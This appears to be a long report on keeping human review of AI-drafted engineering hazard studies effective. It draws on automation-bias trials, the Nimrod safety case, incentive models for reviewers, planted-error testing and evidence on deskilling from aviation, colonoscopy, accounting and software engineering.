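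Step-by-step reasoning from an AI model improved radiologists' diagnoses in a trial reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with or without help from GPT-4. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw its answer with little or no explanation. Seeing five possible diagnoses with short justifications did not significantly improve accuracy over working without AI.

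But the model's answers also differed between the groups. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, and in 15 when asked only for a diagnosis. A radiologist who copied the model would therefore have scored 5 points higher with the step-by-step answers, so most of the 7.2-point difference could come from better answers rather than better checking. An organisation can avoid this problem in its own test by planting the same errors in drafts with and without explanations.

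The evidence for a confidence display is stronger. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 72 physicians with AI training on six cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Unlike in the earlier trial, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy score and a traffic light for each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

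The score covered all six cases, including the three without errors, so it does not measure how often physicians caught errors. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points on each. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light averaged ratings from three language models of different families, so it reflected more than the model's own confidence.

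Something similar could work for a hazard study, with three models giving each row a traffic-light rating and the engineer starting with the red ones. It would help catch a misread pressure or a wrong calculation, as long as the models do not all make the same mistake. All three would probably have rated the trip green if they had worked from Grangemouth's outdated diagrams. The ratings also would not reveal a missing row.

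A second reviewer is the most familiar addition, and helps more when the two reviewers miss different errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors, or 14 of 20, together they would catch 91%, or about 18, if their misses were unrelated. If they missed exactly the same errors, they would still catch only 14.

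A planted-error test can measure how much a second reviewer adds. Both reviewers check the same drafts without seeing each other's comments, and the organisation counts the errors that at least one of them caught. If the first reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors and the two together catch 16, the second reviewer has added two. The organisation can then compare that gain with what the same hours would achieve if used differently, for instance with an operator as the second reviewer instead of another engineer.

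## Giving reviewers the time, authority and incentive to disagree

An engineer who notices an error in an AI's draft can still let it pass. Suppose the separator study is due in an hour, and its reviewer suspects that the relief valve is too small for the gas coming through the inlet valve. Checking would take half an hour, and if the reviewer is right, the project needs a bigger valve. Whether the reviewer raises the concern depends on how much time is left, whether a reviewer can hold the document back, who would hear the objection, and what happened to the last person who objected and was wrong.

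At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said the reasons people keep quiet about safety concerns include oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Another speaker, Cristina Banks, pointed out that rewarding people for having no accidents can teach them not to report any. A company that praises reviews for finishing with no open questions could similarly teach reviewers not to raise them.

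A wrong objection also harms the company and the reviewer in different ways. Suppose checking whether a valve is undersized costs £50, and an undersized valve could lead to a loss of £1 million. The company then gains, on average, from any objection with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing that loss. But a reviewer who loses as much standing by being wrong as they gain by being right will object only when they think they are probably right.

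### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and run back along the fuselage to a hot air pipe.

British rules had required military aircraft to have a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are under control, since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

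The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

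Two organisations could have found this out by reading BAE's reports. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions and signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully and later classified the fire risk as tolerable. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

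Several of the errors were ones that people who worked on the aircraft could have corrected. *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, lists them:

| Claim in the safety case | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | That area had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
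| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 |

Like the Grangemouth trip, the fire suppression system was documented as protecting the Nimrod but did not protect it in practice. Few people at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, knew that the safety case existed.

Haddon-Cave found that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The Ministry of Defence was also reorganising and trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, which drew attention away from airworthiness.

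No AI was involved, but an engineer reviewing an AI's draft is in much the same position as the ministry's team, because both receive a long technical document that somebody else produced and that appears finished. A long run of correct drafts can also make a check feel like a formality, as 30 years of flying did. BAE's reports at least marked the unfinished hazards as open, so a careful reader could have counted them, whereas an AI's draft with "None" in the action column doesn't show that any work is unfinished.

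### Independent challenge and the intelligent customer

Independent challenge means that someone outside the team that produced the work looks for faults in it before anyone relies on it. QinetiQ was independent in that it was a different company, but it made no real challenge. A challenger also has to read the work, understand it well enough to question it and be free to withhold approval. The British nuclear regulator has a guide for its inspectors on the subject, *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023).

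The reviewer's instructions can also encourage disagreement. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases for arguing that equipment was safe instead of examining why it might not be, and recommended renaming them "risk cases". For the separator study, an organisation can ask the reviewer to find a way the vessel could burst, instead of asking whether the draft is complete.

The review also criticised the ministry's team for failing to act as an "intelligent customer", a buyer that understands what it is buying. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as a set of abilities that a nuclear operator must keep when contractors do the work. They carry over well to an AI-drafted study:

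| The customer must be able to | In the separator study |
|---|---|
| Understand where and when work is needed | See that a larger inlet valve calls for a new study |
| Specify what needs doing | Ask for start-up and maintenance as well as steady running |
| Set suitable standards | Decide, before seeing the draft, what evidence a safeguard needs |
| Supervise and control the work | Know which drawings the AI used and whether they are current |
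| Review, evaluate and accept it | Work out that a relief valve releasing 12 tonnes an hour cannot cope with 40 |

ONR states that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and on Deepwater Horizon in 2010. Outside the nuclear industry, HSE's *The Offshore Management of Human Factors Inspection Guide* (2021) also expects oil and gas operators to keep this capability when they bring in outside experts on human error.

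These guides are about contractors, and the customer's job is harder with an AI. A contractor's engineer can visit the plant and may refuse to sign a study based on old drawings, whereas a language model will usually draft the study from whatever it receives.

A company that relies on its reviewers as a safeguard should also be able to show that they are effective. In research on checking tasks, ONR notes that if a safety case claims that peer checks improve reliability, good practice requires evidence in proportion to the claim's importance. QinetiQ's signature would not have met that standard of evidence.

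### Time taken out of the review

When an AI produces in minutes a draft that used to take a week, the review becomes the slowest part of the job, and a manager with a deadline will want to shorten it. Siddique's model assumes a 40% cut in review time, but nobody appears to have measured how much time companies remove.

A cut of that size would shorten the six-hour plan for the separator study to 3 hours 36 minutes. If the engineer still works with an operator to list the deadly events and then compares that list with the draft, 36 minutes are left, enough to check one safeguard instead of four.

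A hurried review produces a document that looks the same, or even tidier, because the reviewer leaves fewer queries. The manager immediately sees a saving of 2.4 hours, or £240 at £100 an hour. The consequences may appear years later, when an inlet valve fails open and the manager has moved to another job.

Records of past reviews can make a cut in review time look justified. Suppose each draft contains ten errors, and reviewers find eight in six hours but only three when they have less time. The number of errors found per draft falls, just as it would if the AI had improved, so a manager may mistake the drop for progress and cut the hours again.

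### What a reviewer gains by checking

Even with enough time, a reviewer needs a reason to use it for checking. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that checking one output costs the reviewer £50 of effort (half an hour at £100 an hour) and finds 80% of errors. The company rewards the reviewer only for finding an error. Checking is worth the effort if the average reward covers its cost:

reward × error rate × 0.8 ≥ £50

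The reward must therefore be at least £50 ÷ (error rate × 0.8). The table shows this minimum and the average cost to the company of two ways of paying it.

| AI's error rate | Minimum reward | Cost per output if paid for each error found | Cost per output if paid for each correct final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £625 | £50 | about £610 |
| 1% | £6,250 | £50 | about £6,240 |
| 0.1% | £62,500 | £50 | about £62,490 |

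If the company pays for each error found, the reward grows as errors become rarer, but the company pays it less often, so the average cost stays at £50 per check. At an error rate of 0.1%, one check in 1,250 earns the reward, which would be £62,500. A reviewer who does ten checks a week would wait about two and a half years for it. Many people would not work for such a distant reward, and its size would also tempt reviewers to argue that correct outputs are wrong.

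Paying for correct final outputs instead would be far too expensive. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who approves everything unread earns the reward 99% of the time, and careful checking raises that only to 99.8%. The reward would have to be £6,250 for the extra 0.8 percentage points to be worth £50, and the company would have to pay it on almost every output.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a rational company might delay using better AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. They also find that oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail, which is another reason to score the AI task by task.

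Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove more generally that when payment depends only on whether final outputs are correct, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This includes payment schemes that use random spot checks or comparisons between reviewers. The proof does not cover rewards for each error found, because those depend on what the reviewer changed.

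A reviewer may also stop checking suddenly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), another theoretical paper, finds that a small change in the ability of the AI or the worker can make the worker stop checking. In the example above, with the reward fixed at £6,250, a check earns £52.50 on average when the error rate is 1.05%, but £47.50 when it is 0.95%, which is less than the £50 of effort it takes.

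All of this is theory, and it assumes that people care only about pay and effort. Engineers also care about doing good work, and may fear losing a licence or causing a death, so many will keep checking without a bonus. Few companies pay reviewers for each error they find, but the same reasoning applies to the usual rewards of credit and promotion. An engineer who spends half an hour confirming that a row was right has nothing to show for it, unlike a colleague who used the time to finish another study.

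As errors become rarer, checking remains worthwhile for the company long after the reviewer has lost the incentive to do it. If an uncaught error costs £1 million on average, a £50 check that catches 80% of errors still saves £800 on average at an error rate of 0.1% (0.001 × 0.8 × £1 million). The company therefore has good reason to pay for checks that almost never find anything.

### Paying for the check, or planting errors

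The simplest solution is to give reviewers £50 of paid time for each check, whether or not they find an error. The cost then does not depend on the error rate. For salaried engineers, this means budgeting hours specifically for review and counting a careful check as completed work even when it turns up no errors.

A reviewer given half an hour to check may still not do it. The company can ask for evidence, such as the hand calculation for the relief valve or the date of the trip's last test. This does not work for missing hazards, because a reviewer with nothing to add may have thought hard or not looked at all.

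Yin and colleagues propose deliberately planting errors in a small share of the AI's outputs and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If one output in 20 contains a planted error, the bonus has to be £50 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8), or £1,250, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The average cost is again £50 per output, plus the work of preparing the errors, but the reviewer earns the bonus about once in 25 checks instead of once in 1,250. This works only if reviewers cannot tell the planted errors from real ones.

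Planted errors also help with a problem that money cannot solve, which is that reviewers may never learn whether their judgement is better than the machine's. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) studies this problem for a person who supervises a machine through a series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. Singh and colleagues attribute it to verification bias, which arises when people see the truth in only some of their cases. A biopsy shows whether the patient had cancer, but if the doctor decides against one, nobody may find out. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, from ESMT Berlin, where de Véricourt and Gurkan work, adds that people who keep overruling a machine therefore do not necessarily distrust machines in general.

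In engineering, the outcome shows even less often whether the reviewer was right. If a reviewer rejects "None" and the company fits a larger relief valve, the vessel does not burst, but it probably would not have burst that year with the old valve either. Bastani and Cachon's reviewer knows how to check but lacks a reason to, while De Véricourt and Gurkan's tries hard on every case and still cannot tell when to defer to the machine. A calculation can settle who was right about the relief valve within the hour, but no such calculation exists for a severity rating, so reviewers need practice on past cases with known outcomes.

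### Arrangements for handling objections

No trials appear to have tested how best to handle objections to AI-drafted engineering work. The arrangements below follow from the Nimrod case and the reasoning above.

Every document needs one named decision owner, who must settle each objection before the company acts on the part of the document it concerns. For the separator study, this could be the plant's process safety manager. The project manager would be a poor choice, because a delay counts against the project.

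The reviewer also needs to be able to go past the line manager to a senior engineer outside the project who can hold the decision. The Nimrod project team worked in a department under heavy pressure to cut costs, and had no independent authority above it to protect airworthiness. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the Ministry of Defence's decision to create such an authority.

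A minimum review time keeps a deadline from cutting the review short. The company should set it before the AI produces the draft and base it on the checks needed, because page count is a poor measure of danger. For the separator study's 20 most dangerous rows alone, the minimum is ten hours. If only six are available, the manager must either find four more or record which rows nobody checked in depth. A minimum cannot make reviewers use the time well, so it works best alongside planted errors.

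Finally, a log records each objection, the evidence that settled it and the outcome. A few entries might look like this:

| Objection | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve is too small if the inlet valve fails open | Data sheet and hand calculation | Upheld; the project will fit a larger valve |
| The trip may not work, as it has no recent test record | Test on the plant | Not upheld; the trip closed the valve |
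| The vessel's rating should be 16 bar | Vessel data sheet | Not upheld; 10 bar is correct |

The second objection was wrong but worth raising, because the plant now has proof that the trip works. If the company counts it against the reviewer, the next reviewer may not object. The log can discourage objections even without penalties. At the National Academies workshop, Tara Behrend described surgical trainees who performed unnaturally because they feared that an AI training system would record their mistakes. The company should therefore use the log mainly to improve drafts and training. If the log shows no objections for a year, the drafts may have been good or reviewers may have stopped objecting, and a planted-error test can help show which.

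The cost of letting anyone stop the work depends largely on how much each objection stops. Managers may worry that projects will run late and reviewers will reject correct outputs. Thirty wrong objections a year would cost £600,000 if each halted a whole project for a day at £20,000, but only £1,500 if each held a single row while an engineer spent half an hour on it. Managers can then reserve the power to stop everything for cases where work is about to start and a mistake could kill someone.

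Delay can also be dangerous. If an objection holds up the repair of a faulty trip, the separator runs without protection for longer. The decision owner therefore needs a deadline, perhaps two working days, and has to decide how to keep the plant safe in the meantime, if necessary by shutting the separator down. The company can use the log to identify reviewers who are repeatedly wrong about the same kind of entry, then offer them training or give those entries to someone else.

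## Finding out whether experienced engineers are losing skill

An engineer who can spot an undersized relief valve today may not be able to in three years if an AI does all the relief calculations in the meantime. A reviewer who has lost that skill can miss the error even with plenty of time and full authority to object. Everyday work may not reveal the loss, because the AI's drafts keep the finished studies looking competent. An organisation has to test how its engineers perform without the AI to find out whether they are losing skill.

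### How unused skills decay

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who learned a skill and then stopped using it. Measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's scores spread, the loss of skill was close to zero (0.01) immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then perform worse than about 92% of people did immediately after training.

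Physical skills lasted better than cognitive skills such as solving problems and making decisions. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* also links greater decay to heavier cognitive demands and to tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as an emergency shutdown procedure. Arthur and colleagues found that people kept their speed better than their accuracy, but they mention a review of spaceflight skills in which speed declined first, so an organisation has to measure both speed and accuracy.

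The best protection appears to be overlearning, which means continuing to practise after first getting something right. Engineers with twenty years' experience have overlearned much of their work, so they should forget more slowly than these averages suggest. Laboratory studies also supplied 88% of the results behind the averages. A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps in practice. And an engineer who reviews AI drafts still does some thinking about hazards. But skills also fade outside the laboratory. Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) noted that researchers had observed a decline in groups as different as astronauts and chemical operators, and that performance on many tasks declines within a few weeks.

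People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but how much faster depends on the skill and the person. An organisation can measure the cost of relearning by counting the practice cases an engineer needs to get back to an earlier score. If it takes three half-day cases, relearning costs £1,200 at £100 an hour. That is cheap if someone notices the loss before the skill is needed, but an engineer can't spend a day and a half practising while a compressor is down.

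### Pilots who could still fly but not navigate

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) switched off. The group's handling of the aircraft was still mostly intact. While descending towards the airport, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 15% of cases without either aid and 8% under full automation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

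The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying. The researchers took away the computer that plans the route and tracks the aircraft's position, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. The pilots strayed by more than 300 feet in 5 of 32 altitude assignments, and the average error in those five was almost 4,700 feet. The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced faults, including a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong. The pilots often struggled to recognise failed instruments.

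In a 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues, pilots who stopped flying for four months also kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures, picture their position and recognise abnormal situations. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly alone in clear weather, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

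Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores to compare, so they could not measure how much skill any pilot had lost. They found a link between performance on the thinking tasks and how often pilots' minds wandered while the automation was on, and suggest that pilots who actively supervise the automation may keep more of their skill. Hazard analysis consists almost entirely of the kind of work the pilots found hard. An engineer who has lost the ability to notice a missing HAZOP row may still use the software fluently and write tidy rows.

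### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

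| Result of examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Doctor found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in the detection rate was statistically significant (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5 points), and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. None of the other results in the table changed significantly.

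The 6-point fall in this study comes from comparing two periods to which patients were not randomly assigned, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed. Some papers call the study randomised, probably because the clinics belonged to a trial in which the date decided whether an examination used AI.

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American gastroenterologists, thinks that differences between the patients probably still affected the result after the adjustments. Zhou also notes that the study has no figures for withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends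 inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. This matters because doctors see less when they hurry the inspection.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests the heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

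The results from the days with AI add to these doubts. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before it arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the AI helped at all, something else was probably lowering detection on days both with and without it, such as the workload or the mix of patients. The doctors may also have become less attentive whether or not the AI was on.

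Margondai and colleagues find it hard to reconcile a true loss of skill with other outcomes that did not change. However, the number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and 14 cancers in total are too few to show much. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

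### Colonoscopy after the AI is gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, and the table gives the share in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. The Polish study used a different measure, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

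| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after using it differed significantly from its results before. For the experienced doctors, however, the statistical uncertainty ranges from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill.

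The study was not randomised either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced doctors took about two years to complete them, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish result to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the harm may fade once people work without AI again. Harm that fades would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill. It would still matter to an engineering organisation, because when an AI system fails without warning, the people who take over were using it the day before, like the Polish doctors, and have had no time to readjust.

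In the longest and most reassuring study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues spent three years observing a clinic with AI in half of its examination rooms. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, reports that detection without AI did not decline and that doctors who were already good at it improved. It also warns that the study covered one centre and that some of the researchers had developed the AI.

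But a detection rate counts a tiny growth and a dangerous one equally. A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. A test of engineers could also mislead if it gave as much credit for spotting a missing label as for spotting an error that could burst a pressure vessel.

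### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

Most organisations do not measure performance as the medical studies did, so they can go years without noticing that they are losing a skill. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case at an accounting firm that used software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The software did not use AI, and the accountants had relied on it for more than a decade (Lenharo, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026).

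Management then decided to discontinue the software and discovered that the accountants could no longer do several routine parts of the job. It had worked so well that neither staff nor managers had seen a reason to check the accountants' skills. In an interview for Athow's article *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI...* (2025), Penttinen says the system was in a way "too perfect". The researchers learned of the loss only because an accountant mentioned it in passing.

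This is one firm, and the accounts of it give no test scores from before or after. The case shows that a loss of skill can stay hidden, but not how often that happens. Penttinen notes that companies rarely let researchers study their failures, so there may be similar unpublished cases. An engineering firm could likewise lose skill in relief calculations and not notice until its AI supplier closed or withdrew a model, or a client refused to accept AI-assisted work.

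### Software engineers who write less code

Software development is closer to engineering design than medicine or accounting is. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports two surveys of professional software engineers who used AI assistants, one in October 2024 and one in April 2025. Ninety-five engineers answered both. 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code. Their effort had moved towards directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it, which Vella and Blincoe call supervisory engineering work.

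This is good evidence, though self-reported, that these engineers practise less. Less practice usually comes before a loss of skill, but it is not evidence of the loss itself. The questionnaires also covered skill development, but the paper does not report those answers. Everyone in the survey used AI, so there was no comparison group. Margondai and colleagues similarly find plenty of concern about deskilling in the wider evidence from software, but no proof yet that AI causes it.

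An organisation that wants to know whether its engineers are losing skill has to give them work to do and score it. Asking them is not enough, because people can badly misjudge their own performance. Vella and Blincoe cite a small randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster.

### Which skills an organisation can afford to lose

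Not every loss of skill is worth preventing. Bhuta, a physician quoted in The Hospitalist, says people have invented millions of machines that "de-skilled" them in small ways, mostly to society's benefit. Few people now miss being able to do long division quickly. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. An organisation that tried to preserve every skill its engineers once had would waste much of the time that AI saves.

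Margondai and colleagues also suggest that generative AI might be different because a language model can put an argument together, which earlier tools for storage and calculation left to people. They treat this as a hypothesis with little support so far, but it fits hazard studies fairly well. An engineer with a calculator still has to think of the questions, while one who receives a finished draft may stop practising that too.

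In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", meaning that people practise one task less and turn their attention to others. The researchers consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. This is a useful test for engineering because it covers both fallback (taking over from the AI) and review (noticing that the AI is wrong). A skill that nobody needs for either can be allowed to lapse.

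| Skill | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering and cross-referencing HAZOP rows | Let it go | Other software can check the references |
| Looking up gas properties in printed tables | Let it go | A second program can confirm the values |
| Estimating how much gas a relief valve can release | Keep | The reviewer needs it to notice that 12 tonnes an hour cannot cope with 40 |
| Listing causes of overpressure from a blank sheet | Keep | Nothing in the draft shows that a cause is missing |
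| Tracing a compressor fault from instrument readings | Keep in every shift team | The fault may not wait until the diagnostic system is working again |

Some skills matter mainly because they support others. Penttinen argues that people get their better insights by immersing themselves in tedious detail, so handing that detail to AI may weaken the judgement engineers were meant to keep. For example, engineers learn which valves tend to stick by reading old maintenance records, a task that looks clerical.

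Planted errors can help when it is unclear whether a review depends on a particular skill. Suppose ten engineers who can still size a relief valve by hand catch 16 of 20 planted capacity errors, while ten who cannot catch only 7. The review then probably depends on that skill, although the first group may also be better engineers in other ways. If both groups catch 16, the organisation has less reason to preserve the skill.

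The skills engineers need can change over time. In 1991, Statoil's engineers no longer needed slide rules, but they needed the hand calculation methods that went with them to redesign the Sleipner base. Penttinen suggests asking regularly how likely a tool is to become unavailable and what changes outside the company would make an old skill necessary again.

### Measuring unaided performance

The organisation should record a baseline before it introduces the AI. It can ask engineers to analyse past hazard studies without AI, using studies with known answers, say 40 hazards in each. They should keep their usual data sheets, calculators and engineering software, because the test should remove only the AI. The organisation should score severe hazards, minor hazards and false entries separately. It is also worth copying Casner and colleagues' hidden instrument faults, for example by giving an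 engineer or technician plant readings in which one transmitter is wrong and no alarm has sounded.

An organisation that already uses AI can no longer measure a true baseline. It may still be able to score hazard studies that the same engineers wrote before they started using AI, or test colleagues at a site that has not adopted it yet.

The organisation needs at least two cases of similar difficulty, because engineers who took the same test twice would remember the answers. Half of the engineers take case A before adoption and case B afterwards, and the other half take them in the opposite order, so that an easier case does not look like an improvement. Testing every six months is a reasonable start, given that the pilots in the 1971 experiment lost cognitive skills in four months.

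A comparison group shows what would have happened without the AI. The simplest way to get one is to introduce the AI in stages and choose at random which engineers start first. The others have to work entirely without it until their turn. Engineers who use it on alternate days can't serve as the comparison group, because the Polish study suggests that habits formed with the AI may carry over to days without it. Both groups also need similar workloads, unlike the Polish clinics, whose workload differed between the two periods.

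Suppose the average share of known hazards that engineers find changes like this:

| Group | Before adoption | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 engineers who use the AI | 80% | 68% | −12 points |
| 12 engineers who do not use it yet | 79% | 75% | −4 points |

Without the comparison group, the organisation would blame the AI for the full loss of 12 points. The comparison group lost 4 points, perhaps because everyone was busier, so the best estimate of the AI's effect is a loss of 8 points. If individual changes typically vary by about 12 points (one standard deviation), the 95% interval for this effect runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of 18. With 24 engineers in each group, it would run from a loss of about 1 point to a loss of 15. A small company may have to pool its results with other companies or combine several rounds of tests.

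Results for one person are much less certain. Among the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, one went from 36.1% before AI to 28.5% afterwards, while another went from 14.3% to 27.7%. Each doctor did so few examinations that much of this change could be chance. Similarly, an engineer who finds 32 of 40 hazards one year and 27 the next may not have lost any skill. A single low score is therefore a reason to test someone again, but not to take them off reviews.

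Finally, the test should show whether engineers have become slower or worse. They can mark where they are when the normal time runs out and then carry on. In this example, both engineers needed only four hours for the baseline test:

| Engineer | Baseline, after 4 hours | A year later, after 4 hours | A year later, after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| B | 32 of 40 | 26 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

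Both engineers would get the same score on a test that stopped at four hours. If further tests confirm the pattern, A can still do the work but needs six hours instead of four. The organisation can allow more time for a design review, but the extra two hours may not be available during a plant fault. Giving A a second case soon afterwards would show whether A was only out of practice. If A finishes it in four hours, relearning took less than a day. More time hardly helps B, who no longer thinks of some of the hazards. Until B has practised and passed another test, someone else should check the AI's drafts for omissions.

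## Training engineers who have always worked with AI

An engineer who starts work today may never size a relief valve or draft a HAZOP without AI. Tests for deskilling compare people with their own earlier scores, so they can miss skills that newcomers never developed. A newcomer's scores can rise every year and still stay well below what the job requires.

Suppose a company gives graduates an unaided test with 40 known hazards when they join, and another of the same difficulty two years later:

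| Graduates | On joining | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Joined before the company used AI | 12 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Joined afterwards | 12 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The later graduates improved by half, so a manager looking for a decline would see nothing wrong. Only the comparison with the earlier graduates points to never-skilling, and part of the gap may have other causes, such as senior engineers having less time to teach. A company with no scores from earlier graduates can withhold AI from a random half of its next intake for a year. It can also set a pass mark based on the job, such as finding every hazard in the test that could burst a vessel.

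Everyday work is a poor substitute for such a test. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, let people ask an AI for help with logic puzzles and then removed the AI. Those who had asked for help did worse afterwards, and their scores with AI overstated how well they would do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI use have a similar weakness because they mostly show people using skills they already have.

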